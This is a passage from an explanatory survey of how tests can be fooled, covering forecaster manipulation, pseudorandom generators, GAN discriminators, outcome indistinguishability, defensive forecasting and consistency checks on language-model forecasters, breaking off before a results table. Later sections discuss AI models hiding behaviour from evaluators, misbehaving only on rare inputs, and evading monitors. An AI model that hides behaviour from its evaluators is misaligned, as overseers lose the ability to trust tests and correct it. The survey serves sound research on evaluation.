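They also proved that their test reaches the limit of what a computable test can do. A forecaster with an oracle for the halting problem can manipulate every computable test that passes the truth, with a probability of failure only slightly above ε. The proof considers the forecaster's possible plans as they branch from day to day, and keeps only those that are good enough against the test so far. Sandroni's theorem guarantees a surviving plan for every finite number of days. Since there are finitely many branches at each step, Kőnig's lemma then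 guarantees that one plan survives forever. The forecaster follows it by using the oracle each day to identify which choices lead to a dead end later. Nobody knows how to build such an oracle, so this manipulation is no threat to a real evaluator.

### Weather produced by a fast program

All these tests allow the weather to follow any probability law. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) also limited the computation that produces the weather, and reached the opposite conclusion. If a polynomial-time algorithm produces the weather, then for every complete polynomial-time test, some polynomial-time forecaster with no knowledge of the weather passes with high probability. This doesn't contradict the diagonal test, because a polynomial-time forecaster can still take longer than the evaluator.

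The keywords that Chung and colleagues give for their paper include multiplicative weights, a standard method for playing a game against an unknown opponent. The method can turn the minimax argument behind Sandroni's theorem into a practical procedure. To see how, suppose that the weather comes from one of a million known programs, each of which calculates every day's chance of rain from the weather so far. The forecaster does not know which program it is, and rehearses before the first day:

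1. It gives all the programs equal weight.
2. It works out the best forecasts for someone who believed these weights. They are averages of the programs' forecasts, and they lean towards programs that have predicted well as the weather comes in. The test has to accept these forecasts with probability at least 1 − ε if the weather comes from a program drawn at random by weight, because they are then the true chances.
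3. It simulates the test against each program separately and raises the weights of the programs against which these forecasts fail most often.
4. It repeats the second and third steps about 2,800 times with the new weights.

When the real weather begins, the forecaster picks one round of the rehearsal at random and uses that round's method throughout. The usual guarantee for multiplicative weights then gives the forecaster a probability of at least 1 − ε − 0.05 of passing against each of the million programs, apart from small simulation errors. Doubling the list to two million would add only about 140 rounds, though each round would take longer.

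The rehearsal needs programs that calculate the chance of rain, and a program that only generates weather may not be enough. In the two-prime example, the process that generates the weather keeps its primes in memory, but a forecaster who has seen only their product must factor it to know what comes next.

If Chung and colleagues' theorem covered this weather, and if their "complete" test meant one that passes the truth in Fortnow and Vohra's sense, an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster could pass the factoring test and so factor products of random primes. If factoring is hard, at least one of these conditions must fail. Most likely, the theorem does not cover this weather because it requires a polynomial-time Nature to calculate each day's chance of rain from the public record, without any hidden memory. The other possibility is that a complete test only has to accept informed forecasters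 who run in polynomial time. The factoring test would not be complete in that sense, because a forecaster might know exactly how Nature picks its primes and still be unable to find the ones it picked. Both explanations are inferences from comparing the two results.

Recent work in learning theory confirms that producing a sequence can be much easier than forecasting it. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) construct a universal simulator for all processes that a computer can sample within a given polynomial time. If a 100-bit program produces the weather, the simulator gives a weather record of any length at least about 2⁻¹¹³ of its true probability, up to a constant factor. Over 10,000 days, this is a loss of about a hundredth of a bit per day. A forecaster who could calculate the simulator's chance of rain given the weather so far would therefore predict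 almost as well as an expert in the long run.

Drawing complete weather records from this simulator takes polynomial time, but Voitovych and colleagues explain that continuing a record that has already begun is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A forecaster can therefore produce realistic weather for a Nature it knows nothing about and still be unable to forecast tomorrow's weather.

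### Computing power and knowledge of the weather

A system that can factor numbers can pass the factoring test without knowing anything about future weather. It waits for the weather to encode a number, then forecasts that number's factors, and it passes whatever the weather does. In the small version, anyone who can factor numbers below 128 passes. At 270 digits, almost no one could have passed until Weis factored RSA-896, and an evaluator can stay ahead only by using numbers that the strongest system it tests cannot factor. A forecaster who knows that the two-prime process is producing the weather, but can neither factor nor see the chosen primes, fails for lack of computing power.

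The factoring test also catches few ignorant forecasters in practice, because the weather that exposes them may never occur. In the small version, at most 128 of the 32,768 possible records encode a number followed by its factors, so a forecaster who announces 50 per cent every day passes on at least 99.6 per cent of records. Adding a calibration test would not help much, because an ignorant forecaster can stay calibrated and would still fail the factoring part only if the weather happened to encode a factorization.

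As Fortnow and Vohra argue, Sandroni's theorem alone cannot show that a given test can be manipulated in practice. They conclude that the theorem has "little relevance to the testing of practical forecasting algorithms". But Hu and Shmaya point out that researchers have found polynomial-time manipulations for the calibration tests in the literature, which are much closer to how people judge real forecasts. An evaluator who uses these tests cannot rely on the forecaster's computing limits for protection.

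Limits on computation give calibration tests some protection against forecasters who know nothing when each forecast has to cover many possible outcomes instead of just rain or dry. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) proves that if a forecaster could keep the error low on a smoothed form of calibration, in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision, then every problem in a class called PPAD would have an efficient randomised algorithm. Computer scientists consider this unlikely, because PPAD includes problems such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The result suggests that limits on computation can matter for a natural test as well as for one built around factoring, although a forecaster with enough computing power could still pass without knowing anything about what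 it was predicting.

An evaluator may have more success testing a forecaster's ability to find things out. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that contracts based on predictions can separate experts from non-experts when expertise means the ability to acquire information and refine one's beliefs, whatever the expert knows at the start. Factoring a number already in the record does not demonstrate that ability, because it adds no new information about the weather.

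## Fakes that no efficient test can detect

Suppose a program expands a short secret number into years of wet and dry days. Anyone who knows the number can forecast every day's weather exactly. If the program is a pseudorandom generator, nobody else with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than forecasting a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, and no test they run will distinguish this weather from a series of coin tosses. The generator passes because the evidence against it takes too long to find, whereas an ignorant forecaster passes Sandroni's tests because the tester has promised to accept forecasts that match the true probabilities.

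Goldreich's *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008) treats randomness as relative to the observer. In one example, Alice tosses a coin and Bob has to call it while it is in the air. The coin's motion already determines the result, but Bob can only guess. With accurate sensors and a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion, he could do much better.

### What a generator has to achieve

A pseudorandom generator G is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that turns a random seed of k bits into a longer string of ℓ(k) bits. Let Uₙ stand for n independent coin tosses. For every polynomial-time test D, which may toss coins of its own, and every positive polynomial p, the generator must satisfy

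|Pr[D(G(U_k)) = 1] − Pr[D(U_ℓ(k)) = 1]| < 1/p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

The left-hand side is the test's advantage, and a generator "fools" a test if that advantage is negligible. If a test accepts real coin tosses 99 per cent of the time, it also accepts the generator's output about 99 per cent of the time, so a complete test has practically no soundness against the generator. More generally, two sources Xₙ and Yₙ are computationally indistinguishable if |Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| < 1/p(n) for every such D and p and all sufficiently large n. Work on outcome indistinguishability adapts this condition to forecasts.

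Many random number generators in use do not meet this definition. A linear congruential generator calculates each number from the previous one by multiplying, adding and keeping a remainder. For example, one such generator starts at 7, then repeatedly multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. It produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4. Every number from 0 to 15 appears exactly once, so the sequence passes a test that counts frequencies, even though odd and even numbers alternate.

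Goldreich warns that a generator that passes some statistical tests may still fail a new one. A trained neural network can serve as the new test. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on linear congruential sequences. The networks learned to predict sequences whose multipliers and increments were not in the training data, for divisors up to 2³² when training had used the same divisor and up to 2¹⁶ when the divisor was also new.

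### An unlimited tester always wins

A generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 has 2¹²⁸ seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A tester with unlimited time can run the generator on every seed and reject any string that appears among the outputs. This catches every output of the generator and rejects a truly random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But at a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take about 11 trillion years.

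A counting argument shows that more than 99.8 per cent of all 256-bit strings differ from every output of the generator in more than 25 bits.

Deciding whether some seed produces a given string is a problem in NP, because such a seed is a short proof that the answer is yes. If P equalled NP, a tester could solve this problem in polynomial time, and no pseudorandom generator would exist. A proof that pseudorandom generators exist would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP.

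### From predicting one bit to passing every test

A designer cannot try every polynomial-time test, but Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that it is enough to consider tests that predict the next bit. If no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a generator's output from the earlier bits with a success rate noticeably above one half, the output passes every efficient test. The converse is easy to prove, because any algorithm that predicts the next bit can be used as a test.

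The proof turns any successful test into a predictor. It starts with a test D that outputs 1 on a generator's 256-bit strings with probability ε higher than on random strings. It then defines 257 sources, H₀ to H₂₅₆, where the first i bits of Hᵢ come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. H₀ is therefore entirely random, and H₂₅₆ is entirely the generator's output. From H₀ to H₂₅₆, the probability that D outputs 1 rises by a total of ε over 256 steps, so at least one step raises it by ε/256 or more. If that step goes from Hᵢ to Hᵢ₊₁, the two sources differ only in whether bit i + 1 comes from the generator or from a coin toss.

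The predictor sees the first i bits, tosses a coin to guess the next one, fills in the rest with more coin tosses, and runs D on the result. If D outputs 1, the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it reverses it. Let a be the probability that D outputs 1 when the guess is right, and b the probability when it is wrong. The predictor is correct with probability

a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

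D outputs 1 with probability a when that position holds the generator's own bit, and with probability (a + b)/2 when it holds a random bit. The difference is a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2, which equals the predictor's advantage. *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a set of notes from Stanford, states that in general a test with advantage ε on m bits gives a next-bit predictor with advantage ε/m. For example, a test with an advantage of 25.6 percentage points on 256 bits gives a predictor that is right at least 50.1 per cent of the time at some position.

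This method, which cryptographers call the hybrid argument, also shows that a tester gains little from seeing more samples if both sources are easy to sample. If a test separates 1,000 samples of one source from 1,000 of the other with advantage δ, a test of a single sample can achieve an advantage of at least δ/1,000. The tester places the sample at a random position in a list, fills the earlier positions from one source and the later positions from the other, and runs the original test. An advantage that is negligible for one sample therefore stays negligible for any polynomial number of samples.

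### What one-way functions contribute

To defeat next-bit predictors, a generator needs bits that its seed determines but that nobody can guess efficiently, and one-way functions supply them. If a one-way function f maps strings to strings of the same length and never gives two inputs the same output, then f(x) determines x, although x is hard to find from f(x).

Some parts of x may still be easy to find, but a theorem in Goldreich's primer identifies a bit computed from x that is hard to guess. This hidden bit depends on a random string r of the same length as x. It is 0 if the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1 add up to an even number, and 1 if they add up to an odd number. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 1101, the bits to add are 1, 0 and 1, so the hidden bit is 0. Given f(x) and r, no efficient algorithm can guess the hidden bit with a success rate noticeably above one half.

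With r fixed and h(x) denoting the hidden bit, the generator outputs h(x), h(f(x)), h(f(f(x))) and so on. When the output is read backwards, the bits that come before h(y) can all be calculated from f(y). A good predictor of the next bit could therefore be used to guess h(y) from f(y), which would contradict the theorem. By Yao's result, the reversed string passes every efficient test. The original string does too, since a test can reverse it.

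Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, though the construction is more complicated. Conversely, a pseudorandom generator gives a one-way function, because anyone who could recover seeds from its outputs could tell those outputs from random strings. So pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

### Whether the generator or the tester has more time

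A cryptographic generator runs in a fixed polynomial time, but no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from random strings, even if the test runs much longer than the generator. If the generator takes n² steps, a test that takes n⁶ steps still fails once n is large enough. The evaluator in Fortnow and Vohra's diagonal test can catch forecasters with less computing power by simulating them, but someone testing a generator has to judge a string without knowing the seed.

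Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson studied generators that may take more time than the tests they fool, in order to remove the coin tosses from randomised algorithms. Suppose an algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer with probability at least 2/3, and a generator with 20-bit seeds fools it to within 1/10. Running the algorithm on the outputs from all 1,048,576 seeds gives the right answer for at least 56 per cent of them, so a majority vote is always right. The generator can be slow because the procedure has to go through every seed anyway.

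BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a small probability of error. In *Pseudorandom Generators without the XOR Lemma*, Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan (2000) gave new proofs of Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem that P = BPP if some problem can be solved in time 2^O(n) but requires circuits of size 2^Ω(n). Such a problem yields pseudorandom generators good enough to replace the coin tosses in every BPP algorithm.

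A system with more computing power than its evaluator is like a Nisan–Wigderson generator, which can use more computation than the tests it fools and is potentially easier to build than a cryptographic generator. Goldreich notes that if the generator has no time limit, ones that fool every test of less than exponential size exist without any hardness assumption. Such an assumption matters when the generator also has to run quickly.

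### Neural networks as testers

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, for example, and the tester, called the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator does no better than guessing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that even then, the generator's images need not follow the distribution of real images.

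Suppose the discriminator has a million parameters of 16 bits each, so at most 2^16,000,000 discriminators are possible. The fake source draws N real images once, then repeats images from that list at random. For any one discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that its average score on the list differs from its average on the whole distribution of real images by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). With ε at 0.05, multiplying this chance by the number of discriminators gives less than one when N exceeds about 2.2 billion. There is therefore some list of that length for which every discriminator of this size gives the fake source an average score within 0.05 of the average for real images. Arora and colleagues' theorem gives a similar bound of roughly p/ε² images for p parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

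The number of distinct kinds of image in a real distribution can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so two billion images may cover only a small fraction of them. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because its size limits what it can detect.

An evaluator can easily expose this fake by sorting a large sample of images and looking for repeats. About 55,000 draws from a list of 2.2 billion have an even chance of including some image twice. The discriminators miss repeats because they judge one image at a time. The hybrid argument does not rule out this test, because the argument requires a discriminator large enough to generate the fake source's images itself.

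Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, proved a stronger result that covers all polynomial-size discriminators whose scores don't change too sharply with small changes in the input. The proof assumes the existence of local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Under this assumption, for a large family of target distributions, there is a generator network with a constant number of layers whose output no such discriminator can tell from the target. Yet the output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move, on average, to become the other. This holds even when another generator network could reproduce the target perfectly.

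Chen, Li and colleagues also built an example from a generator that Goldreich had proposed. Each output bit records whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ is odd, where x₁ to x₅ are bits of the seed. A discriminator trained by standard methods could not tell the output from uniformly random bits. This agrees with the theorem, but the failure of one training method does not show that every discriminator would fail. Practical tests of generated images have the same limitation. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) acknowledges that accuracy of about 50 per cent from several classifiers hints that real and fake images are indistinguishable but does not prove it.

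### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, proposed judging claims about a model's abilities in the same way. They represent a capability μ as a distribution over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator e puts a series of questions to a black box, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects. Its power to separate a model g from the genuine capability is

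dist_e(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|.

Both the model and the evaluator learn from their own random samples of the capability. The method that produced the model is pseudointelligent, relative to the method that produced the evaluator, if for every capability in a chosen class

Pr[dist_e(g, μ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

A claim of intelligence then must specify the evaluator and its resources. Murty and colleagues list these resources as the number of samples, the range of possible evaluators, the computing power used in training, and the computing power available for asking questions and judging answers. They argue that evaluators should get more of these resources as models do.

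They also reject self-evaluation as evidence when the evaluator comes directly from the trained model. If the evaluator accepts an answer whenever the model would have given the same one, a deterministic model always passes, even if every answer is wrong. The test counts only if the same learning method trains a separate evaluator on independent samples.

This definition is weaker than pseudorandomness, which requires a generator to fool every efficient test. A pseudointelligent model only has to fool the evaluators that one learning method usually produces. Murty and colleagues leave open how many samples an evaluator needs compared with the model. Their framework also assumes that someone can supply samples of the genuine capability, which may be impossible when a model's answers are better than any human's.

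Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what an observer with limited time can learn from data. They consider programs P that run within a time limit T and can both generate data and calculate its probability. They then choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. That length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The other term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

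The output of a generator that stretches k bits to n has an ordinary entropy of at most k. But Finzi and colleagues proved that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is almost n, while its epiplexity is almost constant. If their result applied exactly to the 128-bit generator, the output would look to these observers like about 256 bits of noise with nothing to learn. An evaluator who finds no pattern in a system's output therefore cannot conclude that no pattern exists.

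An evaluator may also be unable to see a relevant difference, however much computing power it has. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents an observer by the groups of inputs it cannot tell apart. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can tell inputs apart well enough to pass every test the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable reply. Another monitor helps only if it separates inputs that all the existing monitors confuse. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can show that it lacks an ability only if we assume it cooperates.

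### Systems that nobody designed to deceive

Under cryptographic assumptions, a trained network can contain behaviour that no efficient examination reveals, although an evaluator can sometimes repair a fault without detecting it. Like the theorem of Chen, Li and colleagues, this result shows that such a network can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. Similarly, Arora and colleagues proved that a GAN generator of moderate size can win against every discriminator of a given size, but noted that a simple training algorithm might not find such a generator.

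Ordinary training can still remove the differences that tests look for, even when no one intends it and training doesn't use the tests. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version of Yao's theorem for language models. Suppose a test can tell a model's next k tokens (words or pieces of words) from real text with advantage α. Lowering the probability of the continuations that the test flags brings the model closer to real text and reduces its average prediction loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. So if no slightly larger model can reduce the loss by that much, no test small enough to build into such a model can tell the two apart with advantage α.

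The theorem covers recurrent neural networks and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which practical methods do not guarantee. It also lets the model's running time grow exponentially with k. This matters in Cao and Vempala's example of completing "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A model has to factor the number to answer correctly, while a small test only has to multiply. If the numbers are long enough, a real model runs out of computing power and the test catches it.

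Passing is reassuring for properties that a small test can check. If the training text contains only correct derivations and a small network can recognise errors, a model whose output no such network can distinguish from the text must usually produce correct derivations too. Goldreich makes the corresponding point about random bits. Any efficient algorithm works as well with pseudorandom bits, because a noticeable difference in its performance would distinguish them from random ones. By the same reasoning, an undetectable difference in an AI system can matter only if its effects fall outside what the tests cover. Murty and colleagues warn that real use may not resemble the evaluators in their definition.

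A fake can escape detection without any cryptography if it misbehaves only on rare inputs. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, an evaluator who picks inputs at random needs about three million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. More computing power helps only if the evaluator uses it to run more inputs or to search for the bad ones directly.

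## Forecasts built to pass every test in a fixed class

An evaluator can sometimes specify in advance every test it might run, such as all programs below a certain size. A forecaster who knows this class can build forecasts that pass every test in it, often with only modestly more computing power than the tests use. Researchers have developed methods for doing this with predictions about individual people, daily forecasts and predictions about whether mathematical claims are true.

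### Outcome indistinguishability

Suppose a hospital program gives each patient a chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can check a single patient's figure of 70 per cent, because the patient will either survive or die. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed asking whether anyone can tell the program's imagined outcomes from real ones. Let o*ᵢ be the real outcome for patient i, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. The predictor p gives the patient a chance pᵢ, and a coin toss with that bias gives an imagined outcome õᵢ. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

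|Pr[A(i, o*ᵢ; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where i is a random patient. Unlike Sandroni's tests, these have no pass mark. A test might compare survival in two groups of patients, and the predictor then has to reproduce the real gap, whether it is large or small. Nor is the predictor ignorant, since its designer learns from real outcomes.

The definition has four levels, which differ in how much a test may see of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate them with a medical board that audits the program:

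1. **No access:** the board sees patients' records and outcomes, but no predictions.
2. **Sample access:** it also sees the prediction for each of those patients.
3. **Oracle access:** it can ask the program for a prediction about any patient, real or invented.
4. **Code access:** it can read the program itself.

At the first level, the predictor essentially has to get the average survival rate right in every group of patients that the tests can pick out. At the second level, it has to be calibrated within each of these groups.

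### Repairing a predictor that fails

Dwork and colleagues build such a predictor by starting with 50 per cent for everyone and repairing it each time a test catches it. If test A returns 1 more often on real outcomes than on imagined ones, by a margin Δ greater than ε, the new prediction for patient i is

pᵢ + (Δ/2) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)),

cut off at 0 and 1. The same formula applies when the margin is negative.

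For example, suppose half of all patients have a genetic marker and 90 per cent of those with it survive, but the initial predictions give them a 50 per cent chance. The test returns 1 if a patient has the marker and survives. This happens for 45 per cent of patients in reality but only 25 per cent under the initial predictions, so Δ is 0.20. The first repair raises the prediction for patients with the marker to 60 per cent, and later repairs raise it to 67.5, 73.1, 77.3 and 80.5 per cent. If ε is 0.05, the process stops there, because the test's advantage has fallen to 0.047. The prediction for these patients is still almost ten points too low, but the test's advantage is only half that error because only half of all patients have the marker.

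Every repair reduces the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. This distance starts at 1/4 or less, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) repairs, which is 133 when ε is 0.05. The limit holds however complicated the true probabilities are.

At the first two levels, each repair adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic to the predictor. If the tests are circuits with s gates, the final predictor needs O(s/ε²) gates, or at most about 400s in this example. At the oracle level, a test may query the predictor q times, so each copy of the test must include q copies of the current predictor. Each repair can then multiply the predictor's size by about 2q + 1, which gives a bound of s·q^O(1/ε²). With ten queries and 133 repairs, the bound is above 10^175 gates. At the code-access level, the tests may take time polynomial in the length of the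 code and in d, the number of bits in a patient's record, and the bound is d^(2^O(1/ε²)).

These bounds show that a predictor exists, but finding it may take longer. The number of patient records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tests, while trying the tests one by one takes time proportional to their number. For rich classes, finding a test that the predictor fails is a learning problem known to be hard.

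### When a small test demands a large predictor

Some of the growth at the oracle level is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues consider outcomes that depend on the number of cliques in a network, where a clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. A test can check small cases itself. To check a claim about cliques of four, it takes each point in turn, asks the predictor how many triangles that point's neighbours form, adds up the answers and divides by four. It can check cliques of five from the answers about cliques of four, and so on. (The full construction asks for single bits and corrects for occasional wrong answers.)

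Each test therefore stays fast while the predictor must count ever larger cliques. If counting cliques of k points among n takes time n^Ω(k), as researchers believe, no fixed polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/ε can bound the predictor's running time. A second lower bound assumes only that BPP and PSPACE differ. It gives a polynomial number of polynomial-time tests, and no polynomial-time predictor can pass them all, although the tolerance is much smaller and the outcomes may take exponential time to generate.

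An evaluator that can query a system can use the system's answers to check work the evaluator could not do alone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should be able to query the algorithm, because a file of its past predictions allows only much weaker tests.

At the no-access level, however, a predictor can be much smaller than the tests it fools. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, proved that for every yes-or-no function of n bits there is a polynomial size s at which some predictor fools all tests of size up to s^100, with a tolerance of 1/10. If a predictor of size s fails to fool one of these tests, repairing it makes it larger and reduces its squared error by a fixed amount. This can happen only a limited number of times, so at some size the predictor fools all the larger tests.

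The right size depends on the function and may be as large as n^(10^300), which makes the theorem useless for building real predictors. It is still a reason not to assume that a test larger than the predictor can catch it. In earlier proofs that the predictor must be larger than the tests, the function is chosen after the predictor's size is fixed, so these proofs don't contradict the theorem.

The same researchers use this result in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) to describe what a small test can learn about a yes-or-no function from a fixed number of random examples. Any property it can test is close to one that depends only on the function's averages over a fixed number of groups of inputs, where a small circuit can identify which group an input belongs to. Such a test cannot detect a change to the function that leaves all these averages the same.

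### Defensive forecasting

Daily forecasts are harder to repair, because the forecaster has to commit to each one before seeing the outcome. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, solves this problem for tests that take the form of bets. A tester called Skeptic starts with one unit of money and bets at the forecaster's odds, never risking more than it has. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, Skeptic has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so a test that rejects the forecaster at that point rarely rejects a true expert.

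Suppose Skeptic reveals each morning how its bet will depend on the forecast p, as a function S(p). Its gain for the day is S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and no money changes hands.
- If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster announces 100 per cent. Skeptic gains nothing if it rains and loses if it stays dry.
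- If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster announces 0 per cent, and again Skeptic cannot gain.

For example, if Skeptic would bet on rain at any forecast below 60 per cent and against it at any forecast above, the forecaster announces 60 per cent. The forecaster can find this forecast to within a tenth of a percentage point by evaluating S about ten times, halving the range of possible forecasts each time. It needs no knowledge of the weather and no random numbers.

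The continuity of the test matters because an opponent could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Defensive forecasts against this opponent approach 50 per cent, and a continuous test treats forecasts of 49.99 and 50.01 per cent almost identically. The forecaster has to randomise to pass discontinuous calibration tests.

Defensive forecasting does not defeat Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test. The test multiplies the factors after they have appeared, while Skeptic has to bet on each digit beforehand. A Skeptic who cannot factor would not know which way to bet. Chung, Lui and Pass constructed a forecaster that can pass tests that are not bets, but only if a polynomial-time process produces the outcomes.

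*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes. Its simplest test compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass this test by predicting dry weather on the first day and then predicting the previous day's weather each day, always with certainty. After T days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain differ by at most 1/T. If it rains every other day, beginning on the first, this forecaster is wrong every day and still passes.

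More tests make such a failure less likely. In Perdomo and Recht's general method, the forecaster keeps a running total of the errors on each test and chooses the next forecast so that the new errors never reinforce the old ones. If there are 100 tests with weights between −1 and 1 that vary continuously with the forecast, then after a million forecasts each test's average result is within 0.01 of what it would be if the forecasts were true probabilities. The computation per forecast is roughly proportional to the number of tests.

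A forecaster who adjusts to the test can even score better than an honest expert. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which weather comes in blocks of three days. The first day is a fair coin toss between wet and dry, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest expert forecasts a 50, 0 and 100 per cent chance of rain. Over 1,000 blocks, the number of wet days among the 50 per cent forecasts typically differs from 500 by about 13, and common calibration measures penalise the expert for this difference.

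A strategic forecaster also begins each block with 50 per cent. If it rains, they announce 50 per cent again on the second day, knowing it will be dry. If it doesn't rain, they announce 50 per cent on the third day, knowing it will be wet. It therefore rains on exactly half of the days given a 50 per cent forecast, so the penalty is zero. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the incentive to do this by averaging the penalty over random subsets of days, since a subset may include an error without the later forecast meant to cancel it. Honest forecasts then have an expected penalty within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

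### Logical induction

Betting can also test beliefs about mathematics, where the forecaster lacks computing power rather than information. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 each day for every mathematical claim. A ticket for a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. A separate process gradually lists proved theorems.

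Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true sells for 0.40, and a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is false sells for 0.50. A trader can buy both for 0.90 and be sure of receiving 1. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without bound. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that is still consistent with the theorems listed so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

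Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, with limits on how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. The permitted gains shrink so fast from day to day that their total stays finite. As in defensive forecasting, the trades have to vary continuously with the prices, or suitable prices might not exist. The algorithm runs much more slowly than the traders because it has to simulate them and search for prices.

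In the limit, the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to price them close to 1, often long before anyone proves them. For digits of π so far along that no efficient trader can do better than guess, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.10.

None of these guarantees specifies when it takes effect. A trader may make money for a million days without exploiting the market, provided its gains eventually stop growing. A market would also still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from any finite record of prices whether a market is a logical inductor. Outcome indistinguishability and defensive forecasting, by comparison, give error bounds for a known number of repairs or forecasts.

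### Users no stronger than the tests

Forecasts that pass every test in a class provide a guarantee to anyone whose use of them matches one of those tests. Suppose a hospital plans palliative care for patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 40 per cent, and the predictions imply that 12 per cent of all patients will be in this group and die. If the class includes a test for "predicted below 40 per cent and died", and the permitted error ε is 0.01, the actual figure is between 11 and 13 per cent. The hospital can rely on this range without knowing how the predictor works or whether its individual predictions are right.

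The guarantee does not extend to anyone with more computing power. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, in a pattern that no efficient test can recognise. A forecast of 50 per cent for every patient passes every efficient test but is wrong by 50 percentage points for each one. Someone who knew the pattern could predict every outcome, just as someone who knew the secret seed of a pseudorandom generator could predict its output. New information can have the same effect as more computation, since an extra blood test might separate patients whose existing records look alike.

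### Checking AI forecasters for contradictions

Long-range forecasts can't yet be compared with outcomes, but an evaluator can still check them for contradictions like the two tickets that cost 0.90. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) put one-sentence forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and found that their answers failed simple checks, such as whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent.

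Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. Their forecasters were eight models from 2024, used with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. Another language model combined these into sets of logically related questions. The researchers asked each forecaster the questions in a set separately, and ran most forecasters on 5,000 sets.

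They measured a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This measure is zero when a + b = 1. For 50 and 60 per cent it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. For 89 and 1 per cent it is 0.057. Both sums are ten points away from 100 per cent, but errors near certainty count for more.

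The table gives results for five of the checks. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger contradictions had worse Brier scores.

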